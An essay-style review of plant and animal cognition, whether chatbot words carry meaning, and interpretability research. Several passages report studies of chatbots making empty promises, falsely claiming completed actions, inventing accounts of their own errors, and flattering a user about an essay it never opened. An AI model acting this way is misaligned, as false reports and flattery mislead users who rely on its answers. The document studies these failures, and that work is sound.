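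Whether plants are intelligent or have cognition depends on the definition. Trewavas defined plant intelligence as growth and development that vary adaptively during an individual's lifetime, which makes practically every plant intelligent. Rosciglione sets stricter conditions for cognition. A plant must combine several signals, choose flexibly among responses and use information beyond the present stimulus, and a simple stimulus-response description must be inadequate to describe the behaviour of the whole plant. Some plants flower only after a cold spell, so they keep a trace of the cold, but Rosciglione doesn't count that alone as cognition. She thinks a few kinds of plant behaviour might qualify as a minimal, unconscious form of it.

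Rosciglione concludes that the controversy comes from different concepts, not conflicting observations. This is true of the calcium wave but not of the peas, because no definition of learning can settle whether a fan changes where they grow. Her own table lists learning in peas as disputed and not robustly replicated. Pecere is more careful and treats the need for replication and the choice of words as separate problems.

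### Whether plants feel

Plants clearly respond flexibly to their surroundings, but that is weak evidence of feeling. Even proof that peas learn by association wouldn't strengthen it much. Mallatt and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, learned to connect a shock to the leg with a shock to the tail. They count this as learning, but like most scientists they don't think an isolated spinal cord feels anything.

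Anaesthetics can stop a leaf from folding. Some researchers take such effects as a sign of sensation in plants, and Pecere compares their work with similar experiments on fish. But the anaesthetic may only have stopped the leaf's cells from passing on a signal.

Mallatt and colleagues look instead at the signals that injury sets off. These travel about a millimetre a second in plants, compared with at least half a metre a second in even the slow nerve fibres that carry injury signals in people. After one such signal, a plant can't produce another for at least ten minutes. Consciousness in animals also seems to depend on signals that pass back and forth between groups of nerve cells, and researchers haven't found such electrical feedback in plants.

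This is good evidence that plants don't feel pain in the way animals do. It can't rule out a very different kind of feeling, because facts about animals show only how consciousness arises in animals. But that possibility alone is no reason to believe that plants feel, and nobody has yet found anything a plant does that feeling would help explain.

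## Whether animals understand without language

Few people doubt that dogs feel pain and learn from experience. It is harder to say whether a dog ever thinks *that* something is so. The answer depends partly on what we mean by thinking. Danón (2026) notes in *Animal Thought* that some writers count very simple mental processes as thought, while others reserve the term for creatures that can examine and correct their own thoughts. Some philosophers argue that a creature without language can't have any beliefs, however cleverly it behaves.

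### Malcolm's dog

In the early 1970s the American philosopher Norman Malcolm gave the example of a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs straight for an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, stands up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anybody watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If that is right, the dog has a false belief, and being able to be wrong is one sign of being about the world.

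Davidson retells the story in *Rational Animals* (1982) and asks what exactly the dog believes. If the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden, a person can still believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree, but nothing the dog does seems to show which it believes. Davidson also thought that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, and he saw no good reason to credit a dog with those.

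Neither point shows that dogs have no beliefs. David Armstrong had already argued in 1973 that when we say what a dog believes, we normally mean only to identify the situation its belief is about, and we leave open how the dog thinks of it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Animal Minds*). Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues against Davidson using Davidson's own comparison between describing beliefs and measuring temperature. Fahrenheit and Celsius give different numbers for the same temperature, and both are correct. Similarly, several of our descriptions might fit a dog's belief equally well, because our concepts are finer than the dog's.

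### Davidson's argument from error

Davidson relied mainly on a different argument, which has three premises:

1. Wishes, fears and all other thoughts require beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature needs the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature needs language.

It follows that a creature without language has no thoughts. To support the second premise, Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket. If he reaches in and finds nothing, he is surprised, because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson held that nobody can have a belief without grasping that it might be false. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) contrasts this with an earthworm that eats poison. The poison simply set off the worm's eating, so the worm hasn't mistaken it for food. If telling things apart were enough for having concepts, he adds, sunflowers would have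 the concepts of day and night.

Davidson supported the third premise with an analogy, which he admitted was not a proof. A person bolted to the ground could see which direction an object was in but couldn't work out how far away it was. Someone who could move about could work out the distance by looking from two places. Davidson thought that a creature also needs a second point of view to understand the difference between how things seem and how they are, and that it gets one by talking with somebody else about things they can both perceive. He called this *triangulation*.

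Triangulation is also supposed to settle what a thought is about. A magnetic bacterium's state might be about the field or the oxygen, and a child who says "table" might be responding to the table or to the light reaching their eyes. Davidson answers that the child and a teacher both react to the table and to each other, and the two chains of causes meet at the table. Ludwig objects that such chains meet in other places too. When two people watching television gasp at the same moment, the screen, the broadcast signal and the event in the studio are all shared causes. A second person therefore narrows down what a thought is about but doesn't settle it.

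Ludwig also argues that one creature can supply both points of view. A walker sees what looks like a man on a hillside, comes closer and finds a small withered tree. The walker now has a reason to give up the earlier belief without anyone else's involvement. Davidson could reply that the walker already has a language, whereas a dog that came closer would only change its reaction. That may be true, but the third premise was supposed to establish it, and the analogy gives no separate reason to believe it.

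### Whether a believer needs the concept of error

The second premise is also open to doubt. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), compares it with what psychologists have found about children. If having "the concept of belief" means understanding that other people can believe something false, most children fail the standard tests until they are about four. Yet children of two or three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be odd to deny that they believe it. If having the concept requires only a capacity for surprise, babies seem to have it before they can speak. In an experiment Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-old babies watched her put one toy behind a screen and then another. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

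Davidson's later work contains an answer to this. By 1995 he held that a creature can't be surprised unless it already has the concept of truth. A baby's long look would then not count as surprise, since the baby might only be responding to something unfamiliar. But this answer creates a problem, because surprise was supposed to help explain what having the concept involves. If we must establish that a creature has the concept before we can call it surprised, its surprise can't be evidence that it has the concept.

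Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as claiming that we can never confirm that animals have beliefs, not that they have none. Couto discusses young vervet monkeys, which often give the wrong alarm call and improve after older monkeys seem to correct them. Davidson compared toilet training a dog or a child to fixing a bathtub so it won't overflow, because neither the learner nor the bathtub masters a concept. On Couto's reading, we can't tell whether a young monkey realises its old call was wrong or has only changed its habits.

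That seems a fair description of the monkeys, but it leaves the second premise unsupported. A belief must be capable of being false, but it doesn't follow that the believer has to know this, just as digesting food doesn't require the concept of digestion. A believer plausibly does need some way for its mistakes to affect what it does next. Malcolm's dog would meet this condition if it heard the cat in the maple and left the oak to bark at the maple instead.

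Space Daily's *Chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary were shown evidence* (2026) describes a test of this ability. The chimpanzees chose where to look for food after one clue, then received another that pointed elsewhere. They changed their minds when the new evidence was stronger but tended to keep their first choice when it was weaker. A sceptic can say that each clue attracts the animal and the stronger attraction wins, without the animal registering any mistake. Experimenters can check this by discrediting the first clue instead of outweighing it, for example by showing that the rattle the animal heard came from a stone, not food. An ape that then abandoned its choice would be treating the noise as a sign of something beyond the noise itself, which is close to treating it as evidence.

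### Brandom's parrot

The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that animals lack concepts because they can't give or ask for reasons. He imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A person may say this on exactly the same occasions, but the person also knows that anything red is coloured and isn't green, and that being scarlet is a reason for calling it red. For Brandom, grasping a concept means knowing what follows from applying it and what would justify applying it. People learn this by asking one another for reasons.

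This explains well what the parrot lacks, but speakers may not be the only ones who can have it. An animal might draw a conclusion by acting instead of speaking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how researchers trained honeybees to fly down the corridor that matched the colour of the room they had entered through. When the researchers switched to smells, the bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. They had apparently learned something like "take the one that is the same", since a habit of flying towards a particular colour wouldn't have helped with smells.

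Brandom could reply that a bee can do very little with the idea of sameness and can't defend its choice. But how much a creature can do with an idea is a matter of degree. Davidson himself accepted that there is "a continuum of cases" and saw little point in deciding exactly where thought begins.

Other philosophers have tried to describe the lower part of this range. Danón reports Michael Dummett's view that animals have only "proto-thoughts", which can't be separated from what the animal is perceiving and doing. A proto-thought is correct if the action succeeds, but it isn't true or false. Ruth Millikan similarly holds that many animals, perhaps all, have only states that describe the world and direct action at once. For such an animal, seeing food and being moved to eat it are a single state, so it never has to combine a belief with a desire to work out what to do. Researchers can test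 for these limits by checking whether an animal keeps track of something it can't currently perceive.

### Jays that remember what they hid

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and wax worms, the food they preferred of the two, in trays of sand. The worms were still fresh after four hours but had rotted after 124. Jays that had learned this searched first for worms after the short delay and for peanuts after the long one. The experimenters had removed the food before the test, so the birds couldn't find it by smell. For a second group, the experimenters had always replaced the old worms with fresh ones, and those birds still looked for worms after the long delay.

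The jays therefore kept a record of what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago, and they used it differently depending on the delay. None of the plant experiments found anything like this. Critics point out that a jay need not recall *hiding* the worm the way a person recalls a holiday. Memories fade, so a bird could learn to avoid worms it remembers only faintly. Clayton and Dickinson were careful to call the ability "episodic-like" memory.

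Even on the simpler explanation, the bird has a lasting record of food it can't perceive, which is more than Dummett allows. Millikan's account fits this case better. As Danón explains, Millikan accepts that an animal's states can concern distant or past events if something present triggers them, and the sight of the tray could do that.

### Apes that expect someone to be mistaken

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues came closer to Davidson's argument by testing whether apes can follow somebody else's false belief. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films while a device tracked their eyes. In one film, a person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched. The man went away, and while he was gone, the costumed person left. The man then came back with a stick to hit the haystack where he believed the person was hiding.

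Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack before the man struck, 20 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the figure was. In a second experiment, with a hidden stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man wrongly believed the stone was. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the first about one time in ten, so the second result is much stronger evidence. The figure and the stone were both gone by then, so the apes can't simply have been looking at where they really were.

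But the apes may have relied on a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", which doesn't mention beliefs. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in 2019. They let some apes discover that an unfamiliar screen was opaque, and gave others a screen that looked the same from a distance but was see-through close up. When a person later stood behind such a screen while somebody moved an object, the apes that knew it as opaque tended to expect the person to search in the wrong place, while the others did not. To explain this result, the rule would have to cover what a person can see, and the apes would have to work that out from their own experience. Doing so still falls short of having the concept of belief, but the result suggests that apes can distinguish how things are from how somebody else will take them to be, which Davidson thought was possible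 only through communication in language.

### Kanzi's imaginary juice

Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo*, tested whether an ape can follow a game of pretend. Kanzi was 43 and had learned to communicate with *lexigrams*, printed symbols that stand for words. As *A bonobo tracks imaginary juice* describes, the experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one cup back into the jug. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup in 34 of 50 trials. An ape that pointed at random would do that well less than one time in a hundred. Kanzi received no reward for his answers about pretend juice, so the experimenters weren't teaching him the game during the trials.

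Kanzi might have believed that the cup really contained juice. To check this, Bastos and Krupenye offered him a choice between real juice and pretend juice, and he chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. They repeated the first test with an imaginary grape, and he located it 68.9% of the time. These results suggest that he could treat a cup as full without believing that it was, which is hard to reconcile with Heidegger's claim that no animal takes anything *as* anything.

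In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique to humans* (2026), the psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggests a simpler explanation. Kanzi may have learned to point to whichever cup has something in it. When both cups looked empty, he may have picked the one nobody had turned over, in case it held some juice. The choice between real and pretend juice doesn't rule this out, because an ape that suspected there was a drop in one cup would still prefer a full one. Experimenters could tell the two explanations apart by pretending to empty both cups and then pretending to refill one. An ape that was only avoiding cups somebody had turned over would then have no reason to prefer either.

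Even on Gómez's explanation, Kanzi does some reasoning, unlike Brandom's parrot. To choose by elimination, Kanzi would have to go from "probably not in this cup" to "perhaps in that one", about a drink he couldn't see.

The study also has limits that reanalysis can't remove. Miquel Llorente, another psychologist consulted by Science Media Centre Spain, calls Kanzi an extraordinarily enculturated "genius" who shows what a bonobo can achieve but not what bonobos usually do. Kanzi followed other people's pretence, but the experiments didn't show that he could start a pretend game himself. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the psychologist Paul Harris warns against comparing him with two-year-old children, who routinely pretend to drink from empty cups. Kanzi died in March 2025, so nobody can test him again. According to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend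 challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026), researchers hope to study apes without his language training.

Kanzi had spent decades exchanging symbols with people about food, drink and games, so Davidson could accept every result and say that Kanzi had the beginnings of a language. The study is good evidence that a nonhuman animal can follow a pretence, but it can't show that an animal could do so without any language. The jays and the chimpanzees bear more directly on that question, although what they did was less remarkable.

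### When a language test ranks chatbots above bonobos

Chatbots now do well on Descartes's test, the free use of language, and on Brandom's test of whether a speaker knows what follows from a word. If someone mentions a scarlet scarf, a chatbot can say that it is red, that it isn't green and why being red rules out being green. The ape Kanzi could do very little of this, so some machines now do better than an ape on a test that philosophers devised to set people apart.

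Davidson's demand for a background of other beliefs has also become easier for machines to meet. In a 1990 essay, he discussed a computer that can report when an Alitalia flight leaves Turin for London. He denied that the computer knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He wrote that it would need much of the basic information people have before we could credit it with any belief. A present-day chatbot can answer questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays at length.

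If knowing what follows from calling something "red" is part of understanding the word, a chatbot that works this out correctly in new cases has that part. It would be suspicious to reject this test just because we expected an animal to pass it first.

But the test used to be more informative than it is now. A toddler who asks for juice can already see the cup, reach for it and be disappointed to find it empty. When only people talked, talking was good evidence of all these abilities. A chatbot can learn to talk without them, so we can no longer infer them from fluent speech. Bonobos have them but don't talk, so we never had a good reason to infer from an animal's silence that it understood nothing. This counts against ranking everything on a single scale by its use of language, but chatbots still deserve whatever credit they have earned for drawing the right conclusions.

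Davidson wouldn't have accepted the ranking either. In another 1990 essay, he objected to the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a computer thinks by exchanging typed messages with it, because the messages can't show how the computer's words are connected with things in the world. An interrogator would need to see it respond to a dog, for example, and to know whether it had ever interacted with dogs. By this standard, Kanzi does better than a chatbot that handles only text. When the experimenter asked him where the juice was and he pointed, both were responding to the same cups and to each other, much as the child and the teacher do in Davidson's triangle.

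## Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

Davidson complained that typed messages can't show how a computer's words are connected with the world. But a chatbot's words may be connected with the world even if the chatbot isn't, because people made that connection long ago. So whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything is a separate question from whether the chatbot means anything by them.

Even when a person is speaking, what the words mean can differ from what the speaker means. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse that "she" needs her medication. The doctor is thinking of Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives the medication to Jane can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Philosophers say that the *semantic meaning* of the doctor's sentence concerned Jane, while the doctor's *speaker meaning* concerned Mary.

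### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how the second islander will reply to the first. One day it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

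The octopus handles small talk well. When the first islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because the second islander often replied that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases the first islander, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate. They argue that a system that learns only from *form*, the marks or sounds themselves, can't learn this relation. In their story, the islander was fooled for so long because she assumed that the octopus wanted to communicate something, as people who write English usually do, and supplied the meaning herself.

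Bender and Koller's example of a plea for help against a bear no longer works well, because present chatbots give sensible advice. When they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Present chatbots may do better because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus in the thought experiment read only two people's messages, but Bender and Koller held that the amount of text makes no difference. They also thought that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always find new things to say, but language models handle new requests without doing that.

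Many of today's models have also learned from sources other than form, such as pictures, people's ratings and tests of the programs they write. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from pictures or interaction, and that tests attached to computer programs would give it partial access to what the programs mean. So their argument applies at most to the text-only stage of training. Their warning about the islander still holds, since a useful reply doesn't prove that the sender meant anything by it.

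The argument is also about what a system can *learn*. Even if the octopus never learns what coconuts are, its word "coconut" might still be about them.

### Whether meaning requires an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. Their argument has two premises:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs.
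2. Language models can't have those intentions and beliefs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says it because she thinks she sees the animal, but the object is a cricket bat. Everyone around her can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant. They add that any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something must settle which one is in use. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and they think the speaker's intention decides between them.

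They don't require speakers to think about any of this. A child implicitly has the right intention if the child's idea of the animal leads them to say "bat".

To support the second premise, they point out that a model's tokens often aren't meaningful units, and they claim that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only before the network's layers adjust the list to the context. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes some occurrences of "racket" towards words like "tennis" and others towards words like "din", and they cite evidence that models separate senses in this way. A model therefore has something like two inner states for the two kinds of bat, and the active one affects what it writes next.

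Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument that these states are about words and not bats. Suppose a community spoke English*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its writings would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and would write the same things. Nothing inside the model would make its words English rather than English*. This seems right, but to conclude that the words are meaningless, we must also assume that their meaning has to come from inside whatever produces them, which many philosophers deny even for people.

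### Putnam's ant

In 1981 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant crawling across sand and leaving a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, or a picture of him, and Putnam held that its trail doesn't depict him. A cartoonist's identical line would depict Churchill, because the cartoonist drew it that way after seeing his face in the newspapers. So whether a line depicts Churchill depends on how it was made, not just on whether it looks like him.

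Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the example to words. Some ants at a picnic happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while a friend called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has just read it somewhere and knows nothing else about Peano. Gödel actually proved this, so the one thing Luke believes about Peano is true of someone else. Yet his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. The name in his message refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, whereas the ants' pattern has no such history.

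This is an example of *externalism*, the view that what words refer to depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker's head. Putnam argued for it in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about "water" but were talking about different liquids. English* is a similar case. If two people can be the same internally and still mean different things, two identical models might too.

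The text that a model learns from also has a history, so the model, like Luke, doesn't need to have met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, and they leave it open. To make membership seem easier, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably wants to get out. The example shows that a speaker can refer to things without perception, but not that a speaker can do so without wants or intentions.

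Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but think that speakers still need an intention to refer to something. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. People who take over a name must therefore intend to use it as others did. Stone and Stojnić reply that the aardvark's owner has coined a new word with the same spelling. On their account, somebody who repeats the old word keeps its meaning without intending to. That fits ordinary talk better, since few people intend anything about how others use the word "Napoleon".

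### Slips of the tongue and photocopies

Stone and Stojnić also argue that the first premise is false of people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false, so it has a meaning even though the contestant never intended to use the word "rats". One could reply that the contestant still has a general intention to speak English, which a chatbot lacks. But a photocopier has no intentions, and a copy of a book means what the book means.

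Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about photocopies, because the machine preserves the meaning of an original. But a chatbot writes sentences that have no original. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that new sentences can inherit meaning too. They imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence somebody has written. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody ever wrote it before, because its words have their usual history and it keeps the structure of the original. If a program drew single words at random and happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", its output would be no more meaningful than what the ants produced.

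Lederman and Mahowald think that language models are more like the program that swaps names. The models learn from text that makes sense and produce more of it, but would produce gibberish if they learned from gibberish. The meaning of the models' sentences is *derivative*, which is close to what other philosophers call derived intentionality.

People learn a lot from what chatbots write, which would be hard to explain if it had no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it and choose the interpretation likely to teach them most. They call the result *ersatz* meaning. But if a chatbot writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, readers would learn more by taking "Sydney" to stand for Canberra, and nobody does that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the imagined speaker follows the rules of English, but then those rules explain why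 the sentence is false, and the pretence seems to add little. It may still be needed for some ambiguous sentences, but most of what chatbots write seems to have its ordinary meaning.

### When a chatbot invents a name

A new name has no earlier use from which to inherit its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had ever called him that before.

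A name in a chatbot's output may get its reference from someone's intentions. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its makers intended every reading to count as a temperature. But Lederman and Mahowald doubt that a model's words would lose their meaning if its makers had built it only to measure how probable sentences are. The user's intentions don't seem essential either, since a program could have produced their request by chance. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader's interpretation is a more promising source, but a reader can just as easily interpret marks that the wind made in sand, and those marks mean nothing.

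They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. If Dennett is right that to have intentions is to behave in ways that intentions explain well, this is evidence that the model has them. Someone who rejects Dennett's view has less reason to think so.

Stone and Stojnić respond with the example of a friend who plays the same game and gives the same description. The friend wants to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but has mixed up the facts. They hold that the text is still about Robespierre, so the description determines who the name refers to, whatever the friend had in mind.

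But the description also fits Saint-Just and Couthon, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and went to the guillotine with him. GPT-4 may not have chosen anyone when it first wrote "Marion Starlight", just as a chatbot playing twenty questions may not have settled on an object. Researchers could check by stopping the model right after it invents the name, letting it continue from there many times and asking each time who the person is. If the answers varied, the model hadn't chosen a particular person when it coined the name. The case for an intention would be much stronger if the answer were always Robespierre.

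### Whether talking with a chatbot is a conversation

A chatbot's sentences could be meaningful without its exchanges with people being real conversations. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that these exchanges are real conversations because each contribution affects the next, which Denis calls *interactional reciprocity*. For example, a researcher puts forward a hypothesis, the chatbot objects, the researcher disputes the objection and the chatbot changes its argument. A book can also prompt objections, but its text doesn't change in response. Interactional reciprocity doesn't require the chatbot to be conscious or to understand as people do.

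This is a fairly low standard. ELIZA's replies also depended on what people typed, though it couldn't develop an argument over several exchanges, so Denis could say it only partly met the standard. Denis also accepts that human conversation involves *normative reciprocity*, in which people answer for what they say. A chatbot can write an apology without feeling remorse, or a promise without taking on an obligation.

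### What asserting something commits a speaker to

Someone who tells a friend that a meeting is at three o'clock implies that they are in a position to know. *The Polite Liar* (2025) uses this example to criticise chatbots that give such answers without access to a calendar. The user relies on the answer as they would on a person's, but the chatbot has no grounds for it.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed a result of this feature of assertion. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without a person's knowing it. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining, and the second half denies that belief. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on such sentences. The models mostly identified that something was wrong. They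 accepted the same words much more often when a pupil called Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then commenting on it. Reading aloud raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't, but it made far less difference to ordinary sentences.

Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, which situation Robin might be in after saying each sentence. The answers didn't match. A model might rule out a sentence in a certain situation, then infer from the same sentence that Robin was in that situation. In their written reasoning, some models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about odd sentences, not what asserting requires of a speaker. The mismatch is good evidence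 for this, but stronger models might do better, since eleven of the twelve tested were models with downloadable weights and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

### Promises a chatbot can't keep

An ordinary chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" won't run again until the user sends another message. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an *empty commitment*, a promise that nothing in the system could carry out. They gave models 293 requests, such as to set a reminder, call back or remember an allergy. Without tools or information about their own limits, four small open models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have done something in 45.9% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it also judged the replies, including its own.

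The better model mostly succeeded by asking questions or explaining that it couldn't help. Every model, including this one, sometimes made a promise without using a suitable tool it had, such as one for setting reminders. Telling the small models that they ran only when a user wrote to them cut their failures nearly in half on impossible tasks, but didn't help when they had a scheduler. Engineers can therefore remove some of these faults by connecting a chatbot to a calendar and checking that the chatbot uses it.

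A speaker who makes a promise must also know who can cancel it. If somebody promises Anna a report by Friday, Anna can release them from the promise, but a passing colleague can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in scripted workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the person entitled to cancel them had done so. Larger models, and models that reasoned first, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, and nearly all resumed a cancelled promise because a bystander said so. Giving an agent the right rule and a record of its promises helped. But an agent that follows the rule only because it is in the instructions may be following a procedure rather than keeping its word.

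### Whether anyone can hold a chatbot to its word

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that better behaviour can't close this gap. Following Brandom, Fenoglio holds that committing oneself means having a place in a practice where others can demand reasons, withdraw their trust and make one bear the consequences. In a conversation with a chatbot, only the people judge whether an answer is correct, and only people are accountable for what happens next. If a company's chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the customer will complain to the company.

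But customers do the same when an employee makes the promise, and we don't conclude that the employee committed to nothing. The difference must be that the employee can also be blamed, lose the job or feel ashamed. Developers can retrain or withdraw a chatbot that makes bad promises, but it isn't clear that this is a penalty *for the chatbot*. Thompson would say nothing can be bad for it because it doesn't have to keep itself going.

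Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could meet this standard, because having a place in a practice isn't an ability. Evidence about what chatbots can do therefore can't refute the view, but for the same reason the view can show only who is accountable under present arrangements. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a place, so the argument doesn't show that machines are incapable of making commitments.

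### Whether a chatbot is involved with the other person

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, argue that a chatbot appears to be a partner when no one is there. In one exchange, a user asked for the SHA-256 hash of a number, a string of characters that a computer can calculate by a fixed procedure. The chatbot gave the wrong hash. When the user asked why, it said it might have confused it with another hash "in cache", and then said it had been "lazy and overconfident". Brosnahan and Lipińska say that no such processes had taken place.

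This is good evidence that chatbots give unreliable accounts of themselves, but weaker evidence that they aren't conscious, because people also invent explanations for their own mistakes. Brosnahan and Lipińska assume from the start that chatbots aren't conscious and examine what that means for users. Lonely or distressed people may find it hard to stop talking to something that seems to understand them, and may excuse its errors as the limits of a mind. Brosnahan and Lipińska cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. They note that the figure doesn't show whether the distress began before or after the person used the chatbot.

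Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent words to seeing a face in a cloud, and call it *linguistic pareidolia*. They point out that better conversation would strengthen the impression whether or not it was correct. So a user's feeling that the chatbot cares is poor evidence that it does.

Chatbot training gives a further reason for doubt. Stone and Stojnić stress that it rewards replies that raters tend to like rather than replies that suit the particular user. That would explain why ChatGPT told Guinzburg that one of her essays was "stunning" without having opened it, and later offered to write a letter she hadn't asked for. They think such flattery would be manipulative even if it were true, because it encourages people to keep using the product.

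Still, a system that learned to please raters could learn to attend to what a particular user says, since raters like that too. A chatbot that adjusts its explanation when someone is confused is responding to that person, at least in Denis's sense. A chatbot would show stronger evidence of involvement if it kept track of one person's needs over several weeks and went on helping when flattery would have got a better rating. A sceptic could then reasonably ask whether helping that person was the chatbot's own goal or one its developers had given it.

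## Whether what is found inside language models is understanding

A chatbot that has memorised an answer and one that has worked it out can print the same words. We usually tell the difference in people by asking new questions. With a language model, researchers can also look inside, because they can read and change any number in the network and then run it again. This research is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

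Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research into the inner workings of language models has already found enough to credit them with some understanding. They use "understanding" to mean a grasp of how things are connected, such as a plumber's grasp of why a boiler cuts out.

### How researchers read a network's states

While a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers think that models represent a property, such as furriness, as a direction in this space, so that activations for text about cats lie further along it than activations for text about bridges.

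A *probe* is a small program that looks for such a direction. Researchers collect activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it. The probe then learns a list of weights **w** and a number *b* such that

**w** · **x** + *b*

is positive when the activations **x** come from a text with the property and negative otherwise. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If there were only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights 2 and −1 and *b* = −4, the score would be 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so the probe would report that the property was present.

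A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. Models also represent more properties in a layer than it has neurons, by using directions that overlap slightly, so a single neuron may help represent hundreds of properties. To separate these properties, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. They then check which texts make each entry large. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found millions of these entries, or *features*, in Claude 3 Sonnet. One was large for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. Researchers still disagree about how reliably the method finds the directions that a model uses.

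### Why a state has to cause behaviour

A probe may succeed even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate simulation that has no variable for jet streams. Someone who knew enough could still work out from its numbers where the jet streams were, but we wouldn't say the simulation understands jet streams.

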